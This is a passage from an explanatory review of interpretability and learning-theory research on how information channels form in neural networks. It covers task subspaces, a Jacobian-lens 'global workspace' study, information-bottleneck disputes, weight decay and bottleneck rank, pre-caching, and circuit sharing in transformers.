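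They found the directions in the stream that vary most closely with the output vectors of the correct answers, and kept enough of them to account for 98% of this shared variation, which took 68 to 73 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt and, at the last token in layer 30, replaced only that part of the stream with its value from the intact prompt.

Accuracy was 66.0% on intact prompts and 40.0% on corrupted ones. Replacing 73 dimensions of the stream raised accuracy on corrupted prompts to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the difference. Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. In a separate test, inserting the 73-dimensional part from a prompt about another relation made the model give that relation's answer 58.8% of the time. With random directions, or directions fitted to unrelated tasks, the rate was about 2 to 3%, close to the 2.5% measured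 without intervention.

Tang and colleagues interpret the 73 dimensions as carrying the task the model inferred from the examples. However, the inserted activations may already contain the answer, because they come from an intact prompt with the same question and layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model. The method makes this more likely, because it selects directions by how well they predict the answer's output vector. Inserting activations from a question about France into one about Japan could distinguish the two explanations. If the model then answered "Tokyo", the activations would have carried the relation, and if it answered "Paris", they would have carried the answer.

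Other results give the task interpretation some support. With the same relations written in three prompt formats, activations within the subspace grouped by relation and hardly at all by format. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, since the answers to questions about capitals also resemble one another.

The other dimensions also carry some of the signal. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that the examples cause in the stream and added parts of it to a prompt with no examples. With 12 examples, adding the part within the 73 dimensions gave an accuracy of about 66%, and adding the part outside them gave 58%. The full model reached 75%. They therefore describe the subspace as the dominant carrier of the recoverable signal, not the only one.

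The subspace recovered less in a test of language choice. The examples paired English words with either French or Spanish translations, and the model had to infer which language to use. Replacing 92 dimensions recovered 40.5% of the difference in accuracy, while replacing the whole stream recovered 72.0%.

This is fairly good evidence that information relevant to the task concentrates in a small part of the stream near the output, but weak evidence of a long channel, because the model assembles the information in those 73 dimensions late and uses it within a few layers. In the factual tasks, replacing the entire stream had almost no effect up to layer 14 and became highly effective only after layer 21.

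### A shared workspace in the middle layers

Stronger evidence of sharing across depth comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which borrows global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run mostly in isolation, and a shared workspace makes a small amount of information available to all of them.

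To look for something similar in language models, they used a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same position and every later one, then averaged the resulting Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying J by the output matrix gives one direction for each vocabulary token. A change along that direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the token now or later.

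Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted when told to "Count to five and introspect deeply". But in its middle layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and showed the next token in the last few layers. Any shared format therefore seems to span only the middle of the model.

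The J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues call it, is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the directions may together span the entire stream. The J-space is narrow only in that few directions are strongly active at once. Even a few can carry a lot of information. Choosing 10 tokens out of 50,000 specifies about 134 bits, before counting how strongly each is active.

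Two of their tests help show whether this space works as a shared channel. With the space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. They also found that J-space directions line up with the weights of more components, both earlier and later, than other directions that represent concepts do. Many parts of the model could therefore write to this space and read from it.

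Gurnee and colleagues also tested the same idea by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. After training, words related to the reflections appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. If the model uses the same representations to explain itself and to decide what to do, training one use will also affect the other.

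However, part of this evidence follows from the method. The lens selects directions that influence later outputs on average over many contexts, so we should expect them to have wide effects downstream. The match with earlier components is more informative because the definition of the lens doesn't require it. The loss of reasoning is also informative if suppressing other directions by the same amount does less harm.

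Gurnee and colleagues limit their comparison with the brain because a transformer has no clearly separate input processes and shares information within a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops of global workspace theory. An invited assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, accepts that the lens finds something significant, whether or not it resembles a workspace, but warns that post-hoc analysis is easy to overinterpret.

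In its basic form, the lens misses concepts that take several tokens to express, because it has only one direction per token. Averaging also hides some channels. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens won't show it. Such a channel could still be strong on every input, like the signals in GPT-2 small whose meaning depends on sentence structure.

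## Does a trained channel carry only what the task needs?

Wentworth's third premise is that training keeps a channel about as small as the task allows. A channel could be larger than that if it carried facts the task doesn't use, or if it used more dimensions than the useful facts require. A widely read 2017 paper claimed that ordinary training removes the unused facts from every layer, and researchers have argued about this claim since.

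### The information bottleneck

The claim builds on the information bottleneck, a standard for judging summaries. Let X be a network's input, Y the label it has to predict, and T the activations of one layer. An ideal layer keeps everything that X reveals about Y and as little else about X as possible. These aims usually conflict, so the theory looks for the layer that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

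where β is the number of bits about the input that it is worth keeping to gain one bit about the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training brings layers close to keeping only the information the task needs, although the loss does not require it. They trained small tanh networks on 12 binary inputs, whose 4,096 equally likely patterns carry 12 bits. The inputs represented 12 points on a sphere, and the yes-or-no label stayed the same when the sphere rotated. Grouping the patterns that rotate into one another gives 64 groups. A layer that records only the group therefore holds at most 6 bits, yet it predicts the label as well as the full input does.

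Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training with 50 random starts. They reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They attributed this loss to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches of examples. Once the error is small, chance differences between batches dominate the gradient, and the weights drift among the many settings that fit the data. They believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting, which is fitting the training examples in ways that fail on new ones. If they were right, gradient descent alone would make the third premise true.

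### Compression or clustering?

These networks are deterministic, so a layer that keeps all 4,096 patterns distinct holds 12 bits throughout training. The measured loss came from the method of estimating information, which divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated all of a neuron's activations within one bin as identical.

Suppose two inputs give a neuron sums of 1 and 1.5. Tanh maps these to about 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into different bins. If training doubles the weights, the sums become 2 and 3, and the activations become about 0.96 and 0.995, which both fall into the last bin. The estimated information falls, even though the two activations still differ.

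Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim in 2018. According to *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Idnani and colleagues, 2020), they objected that the compression depended on the nonlinear function and the estimation method. Saxe's group saw no compression in networks with ReLU, which doesn't flatten large positive sums as tanh does.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of this kind. Five found no compression, and nine gave inconsistent results. Geiger argues that most of these estimates measure the geometry of the activations instead of the information in them. For example, if 512 inputs, split equally among four classes, each have distinct activations, the true information is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the activations form four tight clusters, one per class, and each cluster falls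 into its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If the whole pattern then shrinks until it fits into one bin, the estimate drops to zero, although all 512 points remain distinct.

Goldfeld and colleagues (2018), whose work Geiger discusses, reached a similar view by studying networks with added noise, where mutual information is finite and can fall. They linked compression in these networks to clustering and argued that the binned estimate is a reasonable measure of clustering.

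A falling estimate therefore doesn't show that a deterministic network has lost information about its input, and this part of the dispute can be settled mathematically. The claim about overfitting is empirical, and Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for it. In the studies Geiger reviewed, convolutional layers seemed to act as invertible functions on the dataset throughout training. Geiger concluded that a good layer can carry more information than the task needs.

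Clustering still matters for channels, because a component that reads with limited precision can't distinguish inputs whose activations are nearly the same. A fairer test of the third premise is therefore whether facts the task doesn't need remain usable.

### What later layers keep

Kleinman and colleagues ran this test on a task from neuroscience. A checkerboard of red and green squares has a red target on one side and a green one on the other, and the correct response is to reach towards the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the colour can't be inferred from the correct direction alone. A network needs the colour to work out the direction but no longer needs it once it has the direction.

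The researchers trained fully connected ReLU networks to output only the direction. To measure usable information, they trained a separate small network to predict the colour or the direction from each layer's activations, then tested it on new examples. In a five-layer network, the last layer ended up with about 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the colour. The result was similar with 10 and 20 possible colours, where the colour could have supplied up to 3.3 and 4.3 bits.

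This supports the third premise, but the second phase that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, compression, was often missing. Usable information about the colour didn't always rise and then fall in the later layers. In some networks, it stayed close to zero in the last layer throughout training, so gradient descent never had to remove it. This fits Wentworth's picture of isolated trappers better than a compression phase, because nothing had made the unneeded colour easy to read in that layer.

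The outcome changed when the researchers first trained networks to output the colour for 20 passes through the data, then switched to the original task. The usable colour information fell somewhat but stayed well above zero, even in the last layer. Gradient descent had built on the existing representation instead of removing it. The amount of colour information that remained depended on the length of the first stage, and networks that kept more information than the task needed tended to do worse on new examples.

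The third premise therefore depends on where training starts. Developers often train a network on a new task after it has already learned another. A channel in such a network may carry facts that are left over from the earlier task and that the new one doesn't need.

Monkeys that perform the checkerboard task show a similar pattern. Neuroscientists recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which takes part in decisions, and the dorsal premotor cortex, which lies closer to the control of movement. They decoded the direction of the reach from small groups of neurons with an average accuracy of 85% in the prefrontal area and 87% in the premotor area. Accuracy for the colour was 57% and 51%, where guessing would give 50%. The premotor neurons therefore carried the choice but almost no information about the colour. The contrast between the areas is small, however, because the prefrontal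 recordings also contained little information about the colour.

The neuroscientists compared these recordings with a recurrent network divided into three areas, with about 10% of the possible forward connections between areas and 5% of the backward ones. Although the network was not trained to imitate the recordings, its first area carried 0.81 bits about the direction, 0.79 about the colour and 0.92 about which target was where, while activity in its third area varied with the direction and hardly at all with the other two. Sparse connections between areas aren't necessary for this result, because Kleinman and colleagues found the same loss of colour information in networks where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

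### Why depth favours few dimensions

The strongest theoretical case for narrow channels comes from weight decay, the penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty weakens a single link without removing it, but has a different effect along a deep chain.

Suppose a signal has to pass through L layers with an overall strength of s. The cheapest solution gives every layer the strength s^(1/L), so the squared weights add up to

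L × s^(2/L).

In a 2-layer network, the weight decay penalty on a channel of strength 0.01 is 1% of the penalty on a channel of strength 1, but in a 100-layer network it is 91%. Weight decay in a deep network is therefore close to a fixed penalty for each dimension at each layer, and training tends to drop a weak channel unless it is useful enough to offset almost the full penalty.

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extended this idea to networks with ReLU and similar functions. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which

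f(x) = h(g(x)),

where g turns the input into k numbers and h turns those k numbers into the output. Both g and h have to be continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces.

Suppose a function has 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The outputs depend on the inputs only through two different weighted sums, u and v, and both sums can be recovered from the outputs, so the bottleneck rank is 2. A 30-layer network might compute u and v in its first three layers and the outputs in its last three, so the 24 layers in between only have to copy numbers forward. Copying one number through a layer takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. Over the 24 middle layers, copying all 100 inputs would add 2,400, computing the 10 outputs early and copying them would add 240, and copying u and v would add 48.

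In general, if g takes up L_g layers and h takes up L_h, the total cost is about

k × (L − L_g − L_h) + the cost of g and h.

As the network gets deeper, the cost per layer approaches k. Jacot proved that, in this limit, the lowest possible cost per layer is at least the Jacobian rank and at most the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes the output. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. In the example above, both ranks are 2.

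This is close to what Wentworth's argument requires. The penalty on a channel is roughly its length times its width, so an unneeded dimension adds to the penalty at every layer it passes through. But in the theory, the penalty depends on the number of dimensions, and a single dimension can carry many bits.

A network could reduce the penalty further by packing u and v into one number. For any finite set of training examples, g can place the examples along a line, and h can map each point on the line to the right output. But h then has to trace a path through all the outputs. If the outputs fill a two-dimensional surface, the shortest such path grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples make it about ten times as long. A longer path requires steeper functions, which need larger weights, so with enough data, packing increases the penalty overall.

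Jacot tested the theory on a network with 13 layers of 100 neurons each, using a function of rank 4 with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. After training, the activations in the middle layers had approximately four dimensions. The nonlinearity had almost no effect there, which suggests that these layers were mainly copying. The sum of the squared weights was about 6 per layer, more than the theoretical 4, because the layers near the input and output still contribute much of the total in a network of this depth.

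In the later paper *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot (2023) proved that almost all the weight matrices in a very deep network of this kind transmit k directions at a strength close to 1 and all the others only weakly. The proof assumes that training has found the smallest weights that represent the function. In actual training on a function of rank 2, shallower networks often settled on too many dimensions and deeper ones on fewer. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero. Jacot never saw a network fit the data with too few dimensions, so the usual error is a channel that is wider than necessary.

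### What happens without enough weight decay

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, looked for this narrowing in networks that predict numbers. One task had 20 inputs and 10 outputs, but all the outputs depended on only two underlying quantities. In a network with 10 layers of 1,024 neurons, the activations in the later layers shrank to two dimensions. Another network predicted four measured running times of the same computation on a graphics chip. These times are nearly identical, so one dimension is enough, and the later layers used about one.

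To test whether weight decay caused the narrowing, they trained an image network to predict a car's speed and steering angle in a driving simulator, using four strengths of weight decay, including zero. Only the strongest produced the narrowing. The other three networks also predicted well on both training and new images, but their later layers kept more dimensions than the task required. In an experiment on artificial data, a penalty too strong for the task still narrowed the layers but made the predictions worse.

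These results are evidence against any version of the third premise in which low loss alone makes channels narrow. The networks that became narrow did so only after their losses had levelled off. This resembles the long second phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, but the pressure to narrow here comes from a penalty the designer chose, which their networks lacked. The narrowing appeared mainly in layers close to the output, so it only partly supports Jacot's prediction of a long narrow middle.

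*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) describes the tendency of deeper networks to approach the bottleneck rank as a common observation in recent research. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) extends the theory to convolutional networks, where the middle layers keep only a few low frequencies, meaning patterns that change slowly across the image. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that stronger weight decay led to lower rank, but notes that comprehensive evidence for larger networks is missing.

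### Skip connections make copying free

Jacot's calculation depends on the weights needed to copy an input, but a skip connection copies its input without using any weights. A residual network can carry all 100 inputs through 24 blocks with every weight in those blocks set to zero. The main reason for narrow channels therefore seems not to apply to the networks people use in practice.

*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) showed that residual networks keep part of the bias toward using few dimensions. The input matrix writes the data into the residual stream, and the output matrix reads the result. Neither matrix has a skip connection, so every dimension they use adds to the penalty. The blocks in between can reduce this penalty by amplifying a signal that the input matrix writes only weakly.

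Boix-Adsera worked out the best balance exactly for networks without nonlinear functions. Let λ be the price of weights in the blocks compared with weights in the input and output matrices. If each block contains two matrices, as the neuron layers of a transformer do, a channel of strength σ in an infinitely deep network costs

σ, if σ is at most λ,

λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)), if σ is greater than λ.

When λ is 1 or more, the penalty on a channel of strength 0.1 is a tenth of the penalty on a channel of strength 1, so it puts little pressure on the network to drop weak channels. When λ is 0.001, the penalties are about 0.0056 and 0.0079. The weak channel's penalty is then 71% of the strong one's, so the penalty is again almost a fixed amount per dimension. For nonlinear residual networks, Boix-Adsera finds a preference for low bottleneck rank only in some ranges of these settings.

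Even where the preference exists, it applies to the network's computation as a whole. A language model has to predict text on every subject, so it may need most of the stream's dimensions. In that case, the theory gives no reason to expect a narrow middle, and it doesn't predict how many dimensions two particular heads will share. The one-dimensional signals in GPT-2 small are compatible with the theory but need another explanation, such as the simplicity of choosing between two names.

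### Counting settings instead of weights

Wentworth and David Lorell propose a criterion that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. In *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, they imagine training two electronic components in series so that an input voltage representing 0 produces an output voltage representing 0, and likewise for 1. There are interfaces at the input, between the components and at the output, and each specifies which voltages count as 0 and which count as 1 at that point.

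The middle interface can be strange as long as the first component follows it when producing voltages and the second follows it when interpreting them. In one example, voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 represent 0, and voltages from 2.6 to 3.8 represent 1.

Once we fix the three interfaces, any acceptable setting of the first component works with any acceptable setting of the second. If the first has N₁ acceptable settings and the second has N₂, there are N₁ × N₂ working combinations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

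log₂(N₁N₂) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂.

Each term on the right is the parameter entropy of one component, the logarithm of the number of parameter settings available to it. The first depends only on the input and middle interfaces, and the second only on the middle and output interfaces. Wentworth and Lorell guess that training will end with interfaces that nearly maximize the total.

Suppose a strict middle interface requires very precise voltages. It might leave 2¹⁰ settings for the first component, which has a hard task, and 2³⁰ for the second, which has an easy one, for a total of 40 bits. A looser interface might leave 2²⁵ and 2²⁰ settings, for a total of 45 bits. The criterion favours the looser interface because 32 times as many combinations fit it.

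This criterion doesn't always favour a channel that carries only what the task needs. Suppose a component (the writer) writes unneeded information along some direction, and the network's output would get worse if later components (the readers) responded to it. Either the writer must stop using that direction, or every reader must not respond to it. If restricting one component reduces entropy by 10 bits, restricting one writer reduces it by 10 bits, while restricting 20 readers reduces it by 200. The criterion then favours removing the unneeded information from the channel. With 20 writers and one reader, restricting the writers reduces entropy by 200 bits and restricting the reader reduces it by only 10, so the unneeded information can stay in the channel.

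The criterion fits the third premise better over long distances in a plain stack of layers. The task doesn't require any part of the route to preserve an unneeded fact, and few combinations of settings would preserve it along the whole route by chance. In a residual stream, the fact persists unless some component erases it, so counting settings gives much less reason to expect it to disappear.

Wentworth and Lorell offer the criterion as a conceptual story and don't test it. A commenter objected that real training tasks are usually compatible with few settings, because a network can always use spare capacity to lower its loss a little further, if only by memorising more of the training data. The interfaces would then tighten as training continues, until there is almost no freedom left to maximise.

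Another commenter replied that a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons has at least 500! equivalent settings, or about 3,767 bits of freedom, because reordering the neurons makes no difference. But the objector had already excluded such freedom because it exists whatever the network has learned, so it can't be used to work out what that is. The objector suggested looking at one input at a time. For example, the weights that store the location of the Eiffel Tower could change without affecting most outputs, so the inputs whose outputs do change would help to identify what those weights do.

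The objection about spare capacity also weakens the third premise for language models. In the checkerboard task, the colour is clearly useless once the network has the direction. But in ordinary text, almost any fact about an earlier passage might slightly improve the prediction of a later word, so a channel that carries only helpful information could carry nearly anything.

### The same message in several neurons

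How many components carry a message is a separate question from how many dimensions it occupies. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) introduces a measure of which neurons pass task information from input to output. Hintze and Adami divide a hidden layer into a set R of possible relays and the remaining neurons, Z. The relay information is the information that the correct answer, the network's output and R all share, given the state of Z. Conditioning on Z excludes information that the other neurons already account for.

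A layer of 20 neurons has about a million possible sets R. Hintze and Adami therefore start with all 20 in R and repeatedly take out the neuron whose removal loses the least information, which takes 210 calculations. When they checked every possible set, fewer than 0.9% had at least as much information as the set this search found.

One study compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden neurons. The first combined ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and trained to detect a single digit, so the researchers knew in advance which neurons relayed what. The study's method for finding relay neurons identified the correct pairs. The second network was trained on all ten digits together, and its information was spread over many neurons with no clear grouping. Many neurons that relayed information were also redundant, so removing any one of them lost little.

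They then checked these results by disabling sets of neurons. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The measure is less reliable when neurons are redundant. If three neurons together carry the same message as two others, removing any one of the five loses no information, so the search has no good basis for choosing which group to keep.

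Relay information also can't show whether a neuron carries unneeded facts. Hintze and Adami represented the input by the correct digit alone, so the measure doesn't count anything else a neuron records, such as the slant of the handwriting. They also reduced each activation to one of two values, which discards finer differences. Their result is therefore evidence about how many neurons share the useful information, and it comes from a network with only one hidden layer.

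Redundant neurons don't contradict Jacot's theory. Suppose a signal has to pass through one hidden neuron with an overall strength of 1. The weight decay penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, which gives a sum of 2. If 100 identical neurons carry the signal instead, each needs incoming and outgoing weights of only 0.1. Together they transmit 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and their squared weights add up to 100 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 2. The copies don't increase the penalty because they all use the same dimension, so weight decay can limit the number of dimensions without limiting the number of neurons.

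*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes such clones in wide networks, where many neurons duplicate the same key features, and links them to the low dimension of the representation. Dropout also favors such copies, because a signal carried by a single neuron disappears when dropout switches that neuron off. If 100 neurons share the signal and dropout switches off 10 of them, about 90% of it gets through.

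Redundancy makes it harder to find a channel by removing components, as the backups in GPT-2 small's group of 30 copying heads showed. If removing a component has little effect, it may carry nothing useful, or other components may carry the same information. Later components may also change their behaviour when the usual signal is missing, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Recording the other components before and after the removal can distinguish the last two cases. A duplicate carries the signal before the removal, whereas a component that compensates starts to carry it, or carries more of it, only afterwards.

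## Can channels form that training did not select for?

Wentworth's fourth premise ties every long channel to a dependence in the environment, but he notes an exception. If two channels share parameters, selecting for one may also strengthen the other. In his example, evolution may select for passing one particular message and produce neurons, which then pass a lot of other information by default.

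### One writer, two readers

Training could strengthen a channel it did not select for if that channel depends on the same component as one it did select for. Suppose one component writes a signal into the residual stream with strength a, and two later components read it with strengths b and d. The two channels then have strengths ab and ad. Training rewards the first channel and neither rewards nor penalizes the second. To use invented numbers, if training raises a from 0.3 to 1 while d stays at 0.2, the second channel grows from 0.06 to 0.2.

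To detect such coupling, Wentworth proposes a kind of derivative that measures how much the strength of one channel changes with the strength of the other, perhaps averaged over typical parameter values. If this derivative is negative, selecting for the intended channel should not select for the unintended one. He doesn't yet know how to turn this idea into a procedure.

In the illustration, the steepest way to raise ab is to change a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. A tiny step of size ε then raises ab by (a² + b²)ε and ad by bdε, so the derivative is

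bd / (a² + b²).

With a and b both at 0.3 and d at 0.2, the derivative is 0.06/0.18, or one third. It would be zero if the two channels had no parts in common. It can be negative in an attention head, where the attention weights sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others.

The unrewarded channel's average strength depends on whether strength includes sign. Random starting weights are negative as often as positive, so bd averages zero over many networks. But the channel's absolute strength grows whenever the absolute value of a grows, and a test that averaged signed values would miss this coupling.

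The derivative also describes only the moment of selection. Afterward, weight decay shrinks d, because the gradient maintains a and b but not d. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies d by 0.9999, so the unrewarded channel loses half its strength in about 7,000 steps. If the unrewarded signal also raises the loss, the gradient shrinks d too. The unrewarded channel lasts only if training stops early or the reader needs d for something else.

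Lucius Bushnaq replied that the structure that makes channels scarce should also make unintended channels rare, because a network that passes on very little without training will also pass on very little through a channel that training did not select for. This reply is strong for a plain stack. Suppose the unrewarded channel shares the writer but then needs five parts of its own, each with an untrained strength of 0.2. Even if the shared writer's strength, *a*, is 1, the channel's strength is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

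The reply is much weaker for a residual stream. The stream already carries the signal to every later layer, so an unintended channel needs only a component that reads it. Even random directions overlap a little, so strengthening what one component writes also slightly strengthens its effect on almost every later component.

Wentworth also raises a worse possibility, a subsystem he calls an "optimization demon". It would detect which channel training was selecting and attach itself to that channel, so that training selected the subsystem too. The idea is speculative, and he gives no example. Ordinary coupling doesn't require such detection, and researchers have measured several forms of it.

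### Stored for later, or useful later by accident

In ordinary training, the gradient at one position of a transformer comes partly from the prediction at that position and partly from predictions at later positions that attend to it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses this fact to separate two explanations for why early activations help with later tokens. Under pre-caching, a position computes information for later positions that doesn't help its own prediction. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, a position computes only what helps its own prediction, and this happens to help later positions too.

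"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests this question with myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each prediction to the activations at earlier positions. A later position can still learn to read earlier ones, but nothing trains the earlier positions to provide information it can use. If the myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, then later positions need only "breadcrumbs", the features that earlier positions already compute for their own predictions.

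Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires pre-caching. The input at each position is a random number x. The target is usually x itself, but with probability p it is instead the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if each position computes its own sine in the first layer, although that sine is useless for the position's own target. Ordinary models learned to do this, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096 across four values of p. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero had an error of 1.26. At the lowest setting, p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are not part of any later target, yet the ordinary model still computed them.

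Pre-caching mattered far less on ordinary text. The next table gives the loss of models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from scratch on 64-token passages.

| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. About 94% of the benefit remains when nothing trains the earlier positions to help later ones. Wu and colleagues also trained a new model to predict only the immediate next token while reading past activations from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

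In the breadcrumbs case, training selects the two ends of a channel for different reasons. A short-range dependence, between one token and the next, determines what the writer puts in the stream. The reader, perhaps fifty tokens later, learns to use whatever part of that information helps predict its own token. The fourth premise still holds for the reader, because training selects it to read only what is relevant to its own prediction. The premise fails for the writer, because the long-range dependence did not determine the content or form of what the writer put in the stream.

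Pre-caching seems to grow with scale. When Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so they may have kept some pre-cached features, which would make the measured gaps too small.

Other work also suggests that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task, which fits the idea that the environment determines how far a selected channel reaches. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple linear readers to predict upcoming tokens from the activations of three language models. On general text, the readers' accuracy eight tokens ahead was no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations mostly carried information about the next few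 tokens on one artificial task, but about much more distant tokens on another that rewards working backwards from the end.

### The same weights at every position

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which couples channels much as a shared writer does. If a feature is useful at position 50, training shapes the weights to compute it there, and the same weights also run at position 5. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They split the gradient for a feature at a given position into three parts: one from that position's own prediction, one from later predictions that read the feature, and one that doesn't pass through the feature's activations, which is circuit sharing.

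One of their tests used sequences whose first half is random tokens and whose second half repeats the tokens that were most frequent in the first. Keeping a running count is useless during the random half, since nothing can predict the next token, but ordinary two-layer models represented the count there anyway. The researchers then removed both indirect causes, using myopic training to stop pre-caching and separate weights for the two halves to stop circuit sharing. Models trained this way represented the count least reliably, and restoring either cause made the representation more reliable.

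Rofin and colleagues also examined a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello from a list of the moves so far. Earlier researchers had found that such models keep track of the board, though not very robustly. At any moment, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. To find out why the model represents these squares too, Rofin and colleagues calculated how far a small step along each part of the gradient moved the representation of a square towards its final form, and added up these effects over training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals.

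| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The position's own prediction | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions that read the feature | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the position's own prediction has no clear effect on the representation, and circuit sharing seems to contribute the most. These representations are mainly by-products of circuits that serve other predictions. They are also somewhat weaker, since linear readers recover these squares less accurately than squares that affect the next move, and the gap widens in deeper layers.

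This calculation is close to the derivative Wentworth asked for, because it measures how much a pressure for one purpose strengthens something that serves another. But it needs a second training run with the same starting weights and data order, and the researcher has to specify the feature in advance. It also measures only what the activations represent, not whether a later component reads it.

The free rides in Othello hardly damage the match between the model's representations and its environment. Every square on the board is real and matters at some point in the game, so the model represents true facts, though at some positions it has no use for them. Someone who found such a feature would be right about what it means but could be wrong to assume that it has a function at that position.

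Rofin and colleagues found that myopic training raised the loss much more than Wu and colleagues had found. In tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The two experiments used different texts and model sizes, and blocked different parts of the gradient. Wu and colleagues let each position's loss train the key and value weights with which it reads the past. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after the keys and values, so a later prediction couldn't adjust how the model reads earlier tokens. Part of their larger gap may therefore reflect poorer reading of earlier tokens rather than missing preparation for later ones. Simple grammatical features, such as parts of speech, were about as easy to recover with either kind of training.

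The researchers then tested Gemma 2 2B, which is too expensive to retrain. They removed one feature at a time and compared how much this affected the immediate prediction and later ones. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions were less useful for guessing the next few tokens than features that mattered for the immediate prediction. This again favours the breadcrumbs explanation of why a model's activations reveal upcoming tokens.

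### A route left over from a competing strategy

Training can also build a connection that the final solution doesn't strictly require. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with two attention layers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled pictures, then a third picture to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, and each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

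A model can solve this task in two main ways. It can find the matching picture and copy the label that follows it, which requires a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. Or it can memorise which label belongs to each character, look for that label in the sequence, and copy it. The models used the first strategy early in training and gradually replaced it with the second.

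The second strategy needs only one layer, and a one-layer model can learn it. Yet the fully trained two-layer models relied heavily on communication between the layers. In a test that only the second strategy can solve, their accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the first layer's effect on the second layer's values reduced accuracy to 59.3%, and removing its effect on the keys reduced it to 57.5%. Removing either its effect on the queries or its direct effect on the output made little difference.

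Singh and colleagues trace this to a shared second layer. They took copies of the model saved throughout training and gave each one the second layer from the end of training. Copies saved after the first sharp drop in loss behaved almost exactly as they had before the swap. The second layer had therefore barely changed while the model switched strategies. During the switch, the first layer's heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

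Sharing the second layer also helped the first strategy form. When the researchers shuffled the labels in every sequence, which made memorising them useless, a new model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a fully trained model. A second layer from a model trained only on the memorising strategy also worked, but only if they took it from the middle of training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences. So the second layer seems to pass through a form that suits both strategies, even in a model that has only used one of them.

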